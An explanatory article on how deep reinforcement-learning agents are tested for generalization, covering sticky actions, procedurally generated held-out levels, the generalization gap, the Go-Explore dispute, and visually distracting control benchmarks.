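# Testing generalization in deep reinforcement learning with added noise and generated levels, and what can go wrong

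## How reinforcement-learning agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Go, StarCraft and Atari video games and to control robots.

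For years, researchers tested reinforcement-learning agents in the same game or simulator where the agents had trained. They could not tell from a high score alone whether an agent had learned a skill that carries over to new situations or had memorized one particular game. Researchers responded with two kinds of test. They added random noise to existing games so that a memorized sequence of moves would fail. They also used procedural generation, in which a program turns random numbers into new game levels, and kept some of the levels back for testing. When the training and test tasks differ, there may be no single way of acting that is best on all of them.

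### One small maze

A simple example is a maze on a five-by-five grid with a piece of cheese in one corner. The learning program, or agent, starts in the opposite corner. At each step it receives an observation, here a picture of the whole maze from above, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. It then gets a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is −0.01 for each step, plus 1 for reaching the cheese. The episode ends when the agent reaches the cheese or after 50 steps. The agent's total reward in an episode is its return. An agent that reaches the cheese in 12 steps has a return of 0.88, and one that never reaches it has a return of −0.50.

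An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each action. During training, the agent plays many episodes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Most benchmarks that test generalization use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each adjustment can change the policy.

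Researchers describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP) with five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, averaged over the randomness in the task and in the policy's choices. When rewards may come much later, researchers often discount them by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

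An agent often sees less than the full state. In RandomMazes, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, mazes measure up to 25 cells a side, and the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. Two corridors can look identical in that patch even though the goal is to the left of one and to the right of the other. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a function $\phi$ that maps each state to what the agent sees. A memoryless policy, which acts on the current observation alone, must treat the two corridors alike. Cobbe and colleagues therefore gave their maze agents a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so that the agents could use where they had been.

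### Why the test used to be the training environment

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that trains image classifiers, researchers have long split a fixed set of labelled pictures in two, trained the classifier on one part and tested it on the other. A classifier that has only memorized its training pictures fails the test.

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to split into training and test sets, because the agent's actions determine what it sees and a simulator can supply unlimited new experience. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the formal problem also has no separate training and testing stages, since the aim is to gather as much reward as possible.

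Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), who built the standard Atari benchmark, wrote in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that training and evaluating on the same data was poor practice. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, but carried over only each method's settings. On every test game, a new agent learned for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. This split showed that one way of encoding the screen did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. It could not show whether an agent that had mastered a game would cope with a changed version of it. In 2018, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that the field tended to "train on the test set".

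In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues defined *evaluation overfitting* in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* as good performance in an evaluation without good performance on the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. They distinguished data overfitting, in which the learned function fits one sample of data too closely, from environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself fits one environment too closely, usually because its designer has had unlimited tries in the simulator. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a textbook task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. An "algorithm" that starts with the known best policy beats every competitor that actually learns. Whiteson and colleagues thought the bias was mostly unintentional and that even an honest designer could not be sure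 of avoiding it.

To guard against overfitting, Whiteson and colleagues proposed evaluating each algorithm on many environments drawn from a distribution, such as a helicopter-hovering task with a different, unknown wind in every trial. To demonstrate this, they tuned several learning methods on 25 variants of a task and tested them on 100 others. A method that estimated the ranges of its sensor readings as it ran performed about as well as one given the correct ranges in advance. Testing on a single environment could not have shown the value of this ability, because the designer would have entered the correct ranges by hand. They also distinguished *fitting* from overfitting. A controller that hovers well in every wind it will meet is fitted to its target, not overfitted, even if it is useless for anything else.

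They held that data overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because each evaluation could use fresh data. They had in mind agents that go on learning in the environment where they are tested. Their view doesn't hold for a deep network that trains first and faces new levels afterwards, because fresh episodes on the training levels don't show how well it will do on new ones. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated mazes and tested them on separate ones. Agents reached the best possible reward on the training mazes in every case, but those trained on only ten did badly on the test mazes, which shows that the learned policy can overfit, and not only the designer's choices.

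### Contexts

Testing an agent on "new" mazes requires specifying exactly what differs between mazes and what stays the same. Researchers usually do this with a contextual MDP, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) with the example of a website and its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to the site and do not change during a visit, but the site may not have this information. Hallak and colleagues called such static variables the context.

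In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to testing. They define the full state as a pair $(s, c)$ of an ordinary state and a context, and a distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each context. The context may change between episodes but not within one, because the transition function gives probability zero to any step from $c$ to a different $c'$. Each context defines one MDP, which in a game is one level. The set of actions is the same in every context, but the starting state, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), the images and the reward may all depend on the context.

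Very different things count as contexts under this definition:

- A *maze seed* is the number that starts the random generator. The same seed always produces the same walls, so it settles the starting state.
- A *friction value* in the joints of a simulated robot leaves the starting position alone and changes the dynamics, so that the same push moves the leg by a different amount.
- A *background video* behind the robot changes only the images. Its frames move from step to step, but the choice of video holds for the whole episode.

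Kirk and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to illustrate four kinds of variation. The city changes the starting state, the road surface changes the dynamics, the weather changes the images, and the destination changes what earns a reward. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the images, 20 the reward, and 19 the dynamics. They say environments vary the state and images more often because rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

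The agent may or may not see the context. A self-driving car is given its destination, but it has to discover how much grip the road has. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats properties such as gravity and friction as hidden, and its agent infers them from what has happened so far in the episode. A memoryless policy can't use that history. Hidden context makes the whole family of tasks a POMDP, even if the agent observes everything else perfectly.

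A simulator may also use a seed to generate new randomness at every step, and a researcher could in theory treat that seed as a context. Kirk and colleagues choose not to, arguing that nobody controls such randomness in the real world.

### Training contexts and test contexts

As in supervised learning, a researcher can choose one set of contexts for training, $C_{train}$, and another for testing, $C_{test}$. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade games from OpenAI, agents are usually trained on 200 seeds for each game and tested on levels drawn from the full range of seeds. Seeds don't give the researcher direct control over what makes one level differ from another. Levels used only for testing are called held-out levels.

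The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test levels. Its network weights stay fixed, though a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode. In their benchmark of *Sonic the Hedgehog* levels, Nichol and colleagues instead let the agent keep learning for a million time steps on each of 11 test levels and averaged its score over that whole period. This score reflects both what the agent had already learned and how fast it learns.

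Training and test contexts can come from the same distribution, as when one generator makes both sets of mazes, or from different distributions. The standard example of the latter is a robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real kitchen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate distributions for training, validation and final testing. For an agent that manages a computer network, this means holding out kinds of situation, such as link failures and days of heavy load, as well as random seeds.

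When a context is a number, interpolation means testing inside the range of values seen in training, and extrapolation means testing outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on six simple control tasks. For a simulated running robot, the default joint friction was 0.8, the ordinary training range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme range covered 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO with a plain feed-forward network succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the default values, 71% when trained and tested on the ordinary range, and 48% in extrapolation. The extrapolation figure combines three pairings of training and test values, two of which used agents trained only on the default.

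When two parameters vary, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose that an agent trains with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.8 combines values that the agent has seen separately but never together, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses much the same scheme, with three non-overlapping sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

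### The generalization gap

The usual summary of such a test is the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels. For a policy $\pi$,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{train}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, C_{test}),$$

where $\mathbf{R}(\pi, C)$ is the expected return of the policy averaged over the contexts in $C$.

Suppose an agent has trained on four small mazes like the one with the cheese, and its returns on them are 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, an average of 0.89. On four held-out mazes, it finds the cheese twice, for returns of 0.84 and 0.80, and runs out of time twice, for −0.50 each. The test average is 0.16, so the gap is 0.89 − 0.16 = 0.73.

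Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, calls the generalization gap the field's headline measure of transfer, though it needs a reference point, since an agent that fails equally everywhere has a gap of zero. Gaps can be large. In RandomMazes, where the only reward is for reaching the goal, Cobbe and colleagues' agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92.1 on those mazes and 68.1 on new ones, a gap of 24 points. The gap was still nearly 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, and closing it took 128,000.

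## Adding noise to actions and starting positions

The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. Almost all of these games are deterministic in the emulator, meaning that every episode begins in the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore earn a high score by finding one good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it without looking at the screen. Researchers call such a policy *open-loop*, in contrast to a *closed-loop* policy, which chooses each action based on what the agent currently observes.

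Atari 2600 games were less predictable when people played them at home than when computer agents play them. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that the console had no source of random numbers, so games computed a fixed pseudo-random sequence from a starting value stored in the cartridge. Programmers made the sequence advance by one number per frame, even during the title screen. Because people take slightly different times to start playing, each game began at a different point in the sequence. Other games drew their randomness from the player's moves. A computer agent can start on the same frame and make the same moves every time, which removes both sources of randomness.

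### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe an algorithm that exploits this determinism, called the Brute, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The Brute stores everything it has tried as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each node is a complete history of actions and screens up to some point. After each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action it took:

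$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h',b)$$

$h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $h'$ is the new history. Actions that the Brute has never tried get a value of minus infinity. In a deterministic game, trying an action once shows exactly what it does, so $\hat{q}$ is the score of the best continuation found so far, which is a lower bound on the best possible score.

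The Brute then follows the best path it knows, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It does this less often at nodes it has visited many times, so it doesn't keep disrupting the start of a promising run. In the five-by-five maze with the cheese, the Brute would only have to find the 12 moves to the goal once by chance. It could then repeat them for a return of 0.88 in every later episode. The pictures of the maze would give it no extra information, since the same moves always produce the same pictures.

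Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that this crude method, the Brute, outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues got a more mixed result with a different procedure, in which they ran each algorithm for 50 million frames and averaged its scores over the last 100 episodes. They compared the Brute with two learning methods on five games. The first, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), is a neural network that estimates from the screen how much reward each action will bring. The second, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, makes the same kind of estimate from a weighted sum of hand-designed screen features. The Brute won clearly on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* but lost on the other three games, including *Freeway*, where it scored 1.1 and both learning methods scored about 32.

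### Ways of adding noise

Researchers tried several ways of making a memorized sequence fail. Some changed only the starting position. Mnih and colleagues, who introduced DQN, began each test episode with a random number of "no-ops" (actions that do nothing), up to 30. Most Atari games run on a timer, so after a short wait the enemies and hazards are in different places.

Machado and colleagues point out that waiting makes no difference in some games, such as *Freeway*, and that the game is fully deterministic after the wait. Waits of 0 to 30 no-ops give at most 31 starting states, and an algorithm like the Brute can learn a separate action sequence for each. *First return, then explore* (2020) also notes that no-ops make memorization harder but still possible.

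Nair and colleagues instead started agents at positions taken from a human's game. This puts the agent in much more varied situations, but the game is still deterministic after that. The researcher must also choose the starting positions, which can introduce bias, and scores from different positions are not comparable. For example, an agent can score up to 21 points in a full game of *Pong*, but it can't reach that score if it starts late in the game.

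Other methods add noise throughout the episode. The simplest has a small probability of replacing each of the agent's actions with a random legal one. Many agents already explore this way during training, which is called ε-greedy exploration, where ε is the probability of a random action. But a single random action can do a lot of damage. In *Q\*bert*, the character hops around a pyramid, and one wrong hop can make it fall off the edge and lose a life.

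OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, varied the timing of actions instead. Most Atari agents choose an action only every fourth or fifth frame, and the emulator repeats it in between, which researchers call frame skipping. Gym made the number of repeats random. This leaves the agent's choice of action alone, but Machado and colleagues list several costs:

- Every agent has to use frame skipping, and it can't react to anything that happens while an action is being repeated.
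- The discount on future rewards becomes random too, because steps now differ in length.
- The agent still has perfect reaction time, since each new action takes effect at once.

They also considered letting the game run in real time while the agent computes its next move, as happens with robots and in *StarCraft*. The delays then depend on the hardware, so other laboratories can't reproduce the results. The game also becomes deterministic again on a fast enough machine.

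Hausknecht and Stone compared three kinds of noise on two agents whose training they knew. They had evolved both agents by repeatedly mutating and selecting neural networks. One had evolved in deterministic games and had memorized action sequences. The other had evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames, which gave it lower scores but more tolerance for noise. Good noise, in their view, should hurt the first agent and spare the second. They tested both on 61 games:

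- *Waiting at the start*, for 0 to 499 no-ops, changed the memorizing agent's score in every game except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero either way. It also hurt the noise-tolerant agent badly.
- *Random actions* sharply lowered the memorizing agent's scores even at a rate of one frame in 200.
- *Repeating the previous action* for an extra frame hurt the memorizing agent just as much and had very little effect on the other one.

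No-ops defeated this evolved, memorizing agent but would not defeat the Brute. This is probably because the agent had stopped learning and had trained on only one starting state, while the Brute can keep adding to its tree until it covers every starting state.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed repeated actions as the standard for both training and testing, under the name *sticky actions*. If $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the action the game executes, the rule is

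$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" sets the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The noise was designed to depend only on the agent's choice and the last executed action, to make the games no harder for agents that don't rely on determinism, and to require no changes inside the emulator.

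The resulting delays are short. Suppose an agent has been moving left, switches to right and keeps choosing right. The game goes on moving left for exactly $k$ more steps if the old action repeats $k$ times and then gives way to the new one:

$$P(\text{delay}=k) = 0.25^k \times 0.75$$

The delay is zero steps 75% of the time, one step 18.75% of the time, and three or more steps only about 1.6% of the time. The mean delay is $0.25/0.75$, or one third of a step. (The 2017 preprint has 0.25 and 0.75 swapped, as $0.75^k \times 0.25$, which would make the mean delay three steps.) Each step is one frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so the average delay is under six thousandths of a second. If an agent chooses an action every five frames, only about one new action in 1,000 fails to take effect within those five frames.

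These small delays are still enough to ruin an open-loop sequence. Each change of action happens on schedule with probability 0.75, so a sequence with 100 changes runs exactly as planned with probability $0.75^{100}$, or about three in ten trillion. A closed-loop agent observes its actual position and corrects for the delays.

An agent can also cancel an action before the delay does harm, which it could not do if the game delayed each action by a random time. In *Q\*bert*, an agent heading for the edge can switch to a no-op before it lands, and the no-op will very probably take effect in time. Noise can still change which policy is best, since it may make an otherwise safe route along an edge too risky.

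Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game comparison with sticky actions. Each cell below gives the average score without noise, then with it.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
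| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

On *Asterix*, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score and DQN lost 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's score fell substantially, though Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score on two games.

The algorithms were trained with the same noise used in scoring, so the Brute had a chance to adapt to it but failed. With sticky actions, the same choices soon lead to different screens, so the Brute keeps reaching new histories, for which it has no stored values. DQN's scores fell only slightly, which shows that it can learn in a noisy game, but not how a network trained without noise would perform when tested with it.

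Researchers adopted sticky actions gradually. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) turned them on by default in *Dopamine*, a software package for deep reinforcement learning research, although none of the original papers on its four agents had used them. When they compared DQN with a later agent, Rainbow, sticky actions usually lowered both agents' scores, but Rainbow still scored higher.

Rankings can be less stable when other settings also change. On *Seaquest*, an agent called C51 was far ahead under the originally published settings, but another called IQN was ahead under Dopamine's defaults. The two sets of settings also differed in when an episode ends and how often the agent explores, so sticky actions may not fully explain the change in ranking. According to *First return, then explore*, many recent papers were still using no-ops in 2020. Atari scores are comparable only if the researchers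 added the same noise.

### Training without noise: the Go-Explore dispute

Researchers also disagreed about whether an agent has to face noise during training or only in the final test. The disagreement was strongest over *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) reported an average score of 43,763 on the game, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier algorithms and 34,900 for human experts.

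Their algorithm has two phases, and the first depends on determinism. This phase keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It shrinks each screen to an 11 by 8 pixel greyscale image and counts screens that then look the same as one situation. It picks a situation from the archive, loads the saved emulator state to return there exactly, takes random actions for up to 100 steps, and adds any new situations to the archive. It uses no neural network and produces an open-loop sequence of actions, much like the Brute's.

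The second phase turns such sequences into a closed-loop policy. PPO trains a neural network that starts near the end of a recorded run. Once the network scores as well as the recording from that point, training moves the starting point a little earlier, repeating this until it reaches the beginning of the game. The game is noisy throughout this phase. When the network trained on a single recording of a run that had completed the first level, only 40% of attempts succeeded, but all five attempts with ten recordings succeeded.

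Ecoffet and colleagues write that the blog post first announcing Go-Explore set off a debate over whether an algorithm should be allowed to reset the simulator to a saved state. In the blog post, they tested the final policies with no-ops only. For the paper, they used both no-ops and sticky actions, in the algorithm's second phase as well as in the tests. Their fixed action sequences would have failed these tests, so the published scores come from closed-loop policies.

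They defend deterministic training because most practical uses of reinforcement learning will begin in a simulator anyway. If the goal is a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they see no principled reason to care whether its training included a deterministic stage. They acknowledge that this argument fails where no simulator is available and the agent has to learn in the real world. They propose two versions of each benchmark, one with noise only in testing and one with noise in training as well, and claim their results only for the first.

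That seems a fair way to settle the dispute, but it limits what the comparison with earlier algorithms can show, because most of those algorithms were trained with noise throughout, which is a harder problem. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged this difference. They suggested that Go-Explore could handle noisy training if it learned a policy for returning to archived situations, but left that for later work.

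### Overfitting that noise does not reveal

All of these tests check whether an agent can still play the same game after a small disturbance. In their maze study, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether noise could prevent or detect the overfitting they had found in agents trained on few levels. They used three kinds of maze. The simplest was an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. The other two were 13 by 13, one with eight scattered obstacles and one with walls that form tunnels.

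Every maze contained five objects. Two gave a reward of +1 each, two gave −1 each, and the fifth, a key, gave 0.1 and ended the episode. The agent lost 1 point if it had not taken the key after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tried to walk into a wall. The best possible return was therefore 2.1 in every maze. The agent saw the whole map, with walls, objects and its own position marked separately.

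Several copies of the agent played training levels and updated a shared network, while another copy played held-out levels with the latest weights and never contributed to the updates.

To find out how much a network could memorize, they also made versions of the training levels in which each object's reward changed sign with a fixed probability. The level's seed determined which signs flipped, so a level was the same every time it appeared. The held-out levels kept their normal rewards. At a flip probability of 50%, an agent can't tell from an object's appearance whether it is good or bad. It can do well in training only by memorizing each level, which doesn't help on new ones.

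The table gives returns in the simplest mazes for agents with convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Each cell shows the return on training levels, then on held-out levels. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 training jobs for each setting and averaged the returns of the three agents that did best in training.

| Training levels | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | 50% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
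| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

Without sign flips, the held-out return rose from −0.1 to 2.1 as the number of training levels grew, while the training return stayed at 2.1. With half the signs flipped, agents could still memorize 1,000 levels almost perfectly. At 10,000 levels the networks began to run out of capacity, and using larger networks raised the training return from 1.2 to 1.6.

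The type of network also affected generalization, even when training returns were the same. After training on 1,000 unflipped levels, convolutional agents and agents with plain fully connected networks both scored 2.1 in training, but on held-out levels the convolutional agents scored 2.0 and the fully connected agents scored 1.6. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner carries over to the other corners. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn about a diamond in each position separately.

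Zhang and colleagues first added noise during training, using sticky actions with a probability of 0.25, random starting cells, or both. In the simplest mazes, random starts raised the held-out returns a little, and the other two options gave similar results. Agents could still fit training levels with random rewards almost perfectly. Combining the two kinds of noise made memorization harder in the mazes with obstacles but made little difference in the tunnels. Cobbe and colleagues improved test scores with training noise in their platform game CoinRun, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it left most of the overfitting in place.

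They then checked whether noise could detect overfitting. They trained agents without noise and tested them on the same levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the simplest mazes, agents that had failed on held-out levels still earned high returns, so the noise did not reveal their overfitting.

The Brute looks up its next action by its exact history, so one unplanned step leaves it with no matching entry. An overfitted neural network computes its action from the current picture, and similar pictures usually lead to similar actions. Zhang and colleagues' agents also chose their actions partly at random during training, so they had already visited many of the cells next to their usual route. The researchers describe what such an agent has memorized as a "soft" lookup table, which still works when the agent is moved slightly off its route.

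Sticky actions and random starts change what happens inside a level, but the seed stays the same, and so do the walls, the objects and their rewards. A noise test therefore measures how robust an agent is on the training contexts, $C_{train}$, whereas the generalization gap also depends on $C_{test}$.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with individual agents in mazes they picked as representative. One agent had trained on only ten tunnel mazes. On one of these, with sticky actions, it collected both good objects and had 1.97 points when only the key was left. On a new maze, it wandered around its starting corner until time ran out. Random starts did reveal this weakness in the maze it knew. When it began in an unfamiliar part of that maze, it got stuck in a corner and lost 1.34 points by walking into walls. A random start can move an agent much further from its usual route than a sticky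 action can.

Random starts did not reveal that a second agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, had memorized which objects were good on each level. The agent had also learned to navigate from any position, so it could use what it had memorized wherever it started on a training level.

Sticky actions can also lower a good agent's score by chance. A third agent, trained on 10,000 levels, was by far the best of the three at new mazes. But on the same maze where the first agent had 1.97 points before taking the key, a repeated action pushed the third agent onto a bad object, and it had only 0.99. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to affect every agent about equally often, so they should even out over many episodes.

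Increasing the noise did not make sticky actions better at detecting overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tried stickiness values up to 0.99 under two versions of the rule. Their default version repeats the action that the agent *chose* at the previous step, so an agent that keeps choosing the same new action waits at most one step for it. Even at 0.99, the agent trained on ten tunnel mazes could collect all the good objects, because the right move in one cell is usually still reasonable in the next.

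The other version repeats the action that the game last *executed*, so one old action can continue for many steps. At a stickiness of 0.99, every agent failed under this version because the game almost always repeated the initial "stay". Zhang and colleagues attribute their default version to Machado and colleagues, but the delay formula above holds only for the version that repeats executed actions. Their conclusion was the same under both versions, since agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 scored almost the same at every stickiness setting.

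Results from the noise tests and the held-out levels did agree once an agent had trained on enough levels. In the simplest mazes without flipped rewards, 100 levels were enough, but the tunnels took more than 1,000. A researcher can't tell in advance how many levels a new task will need, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping training and test levels separate even when the environment is already noisy.

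## Changing the images and the physics

Sticky actions and random starts disturb an agent inside a level it has trained on. Researchers also test agents by changing the level's images or its physics, two changes that are easy to confuse. Repainting the walls of the five-by-five maze changes only the images. The physics changes if the floor is made slippery, so that a step sometimes carries the agent two cells.

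New images alter only the observation function $\phi$, while new physics alters the transition function $T$. If the new images still show everything the agent needs, the best moves are the same as before, so a lower score means the agent failed to recognize a situation it could already handle. If the physics changes, the best moves may change too, and when the agent can't observe the change, there may be no single best policy.

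### Starting states and noisy sensors

In the simplest control tasks, the agent receives a few numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of a picture. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used such tasks to measure how much variety an agent needs in training. Each random seed determined only where an episode began and, in some tasks, where the goal was. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others.

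About 10 seeds were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a pendulum with two links. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, and agents could handle new box positions after training on five seeds. The researchers then placed five boxes at random and gave the agent a number identifying the target box. In this version, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. An agent trained on a single seed improved on the test seeds at first, then got worse as training continued.

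They also tested memorization by corrupting the reward. They divided the range of one state variable, such as the angle of a pole, into three bins. With a set probability, they multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed the same for a given seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorize them and learned the true reward, unless every bin was random. By contrast, the maze agents of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues memorized random rewards in 1,000 levels, probably because an agent can identify the level from a maze's layout at every step but can tell little about the seed from a pole's angle halfway through an episode.

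Two more tests changed conditions after training. In the first table row below, the researchers multiplied Thrower's starting state by 20. In the second, they simulated a poor sensor by adding random numbers with mean zero and variance 0.2 to every reading. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Change at test time | 1 training seed | 100 training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state × 20 | −101.1 → −101.1 | −49.7 → −50.3 |
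| Sensor noise | −99.1 → −114.8 | −49.8 → −93.7 |

A wider range of starting states made almost no difference, while sensor noise removed more than half of the better agent's lead. Training on more seeds did not reliably protect against noise. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the strongest noise cut the score of an agent trained on 10 seeds from 146 to 79, and the score of one trained on 100 seeds from 122 to 36. Performance can also drop suddenly as noise increases. When Acrobot agents used images as input, noise with a variance of 0.001 barely affected them, but at 0.002 every agent's return fell to about −200, from between −83 and −129 without noise.

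### Video behind the game

A real camera picks up moving objects that have nothing to do with the task, and independent random noise has no such structure. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) argued in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* that standard benchmarks are far too simple in this respect. Some Atari games have less than 100 kilobytes of code, while a robot's stereo camera can produce over 10 megabytes of data per second.

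Researchers replaced the black pixels in 16 Atari games with videos of driving and left the rest of each game unchanged. The agents were trained and tested on the same 840 clips, so the scores show whether an agent can learn to play despite the video, not whether it can cope with a background it has never seen.

In four of the games, the researchers also tried a background of random noise that changed with every frame. Agents generally did best with the black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In *Amidar*, PPO scored nearly as well with noise as with black but far worse with video. In *Beam Rider*, no algorithm found a good policy with noise or video.

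The same change had little effect on four simulated walking and swimming robots. Zhang, Wu and Pineau suspected that these agents were ignoring the picture, so they replaced the whole observation with random noise. PPO and another algorithm, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), still learned equally good policies. The agents had found open-loop movements, much as the Brute did in Atari games. Changing the background can't test an agent that doesn't use what it sees, and the researchers recommend pure noise as a check for open-loop policies.

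### Cameras, colours and new backgrounds

Later benchmarks build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. Scores run from 0 to 1,000. The standard version has a plain background and the same camera view throughout, so everything that changes in the picture matters to the task.

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) varies the camera position, the colours of all objects and the background video, but keeps the physics the same. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes. The camera can swing by up to $\pi\beta/2$ radians, and its distance ranges from $1-0.5\beta$ to $1+1.5\beta$ times the original. The "easy" benchmark uses $\beta = 0.1$ and four videos, so the camera swings by at most 9 degrees in each direction. "Medium" uses $\beta = 0.2$ and eight videos. The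 distractions either stay fixed during an episode or change smoothly.

The table gives average scores over six tasks for two learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and QT-Opt. Both trained on randomly cropped images, which greatly improves learning from pictures.

| Distractions | SAC | QT-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, still | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, moving | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, still | 113 | 165 |
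| Medium, moving | 89 | 103 |

These agents also faced the distractions during training. To get a minimum baseline score, Stone and colleagues trained "blind" agents with the camera turned away from the task. On the medium benchmark with moving distractions, sighted agents scored only slightly higher than blind ones. The two algorithms performed about equally without distractions, but QT-Opt was clearly ahead on the easy benchmark.

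The distractions did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. With medium, moving distractions, QT-Opt kept 52% of its score when only the camera varied, 91% when only the colours did and 83% when only the background did. With all three, it kept 13%, compared with the 39% expected if the effects were independent.

In a separate experiment, agents were trained on the plain scene and tested with one distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2, a colour setting of 0.6, or with a background video blended in at less than 10% strength. Training on more videos helped agents handle unseen videos, but only up to a point.

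*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which makes this kind of test the standard procedure. An agent trains in one fixed scene and is then tested zero-shot on new images, with the physics and the task unchanged. Two test sets change the colours, one mildly and one strongly. The other two add video: "video_easy" replaces only the distant background, while "video_hard" replaces everything around the body, including the floor.

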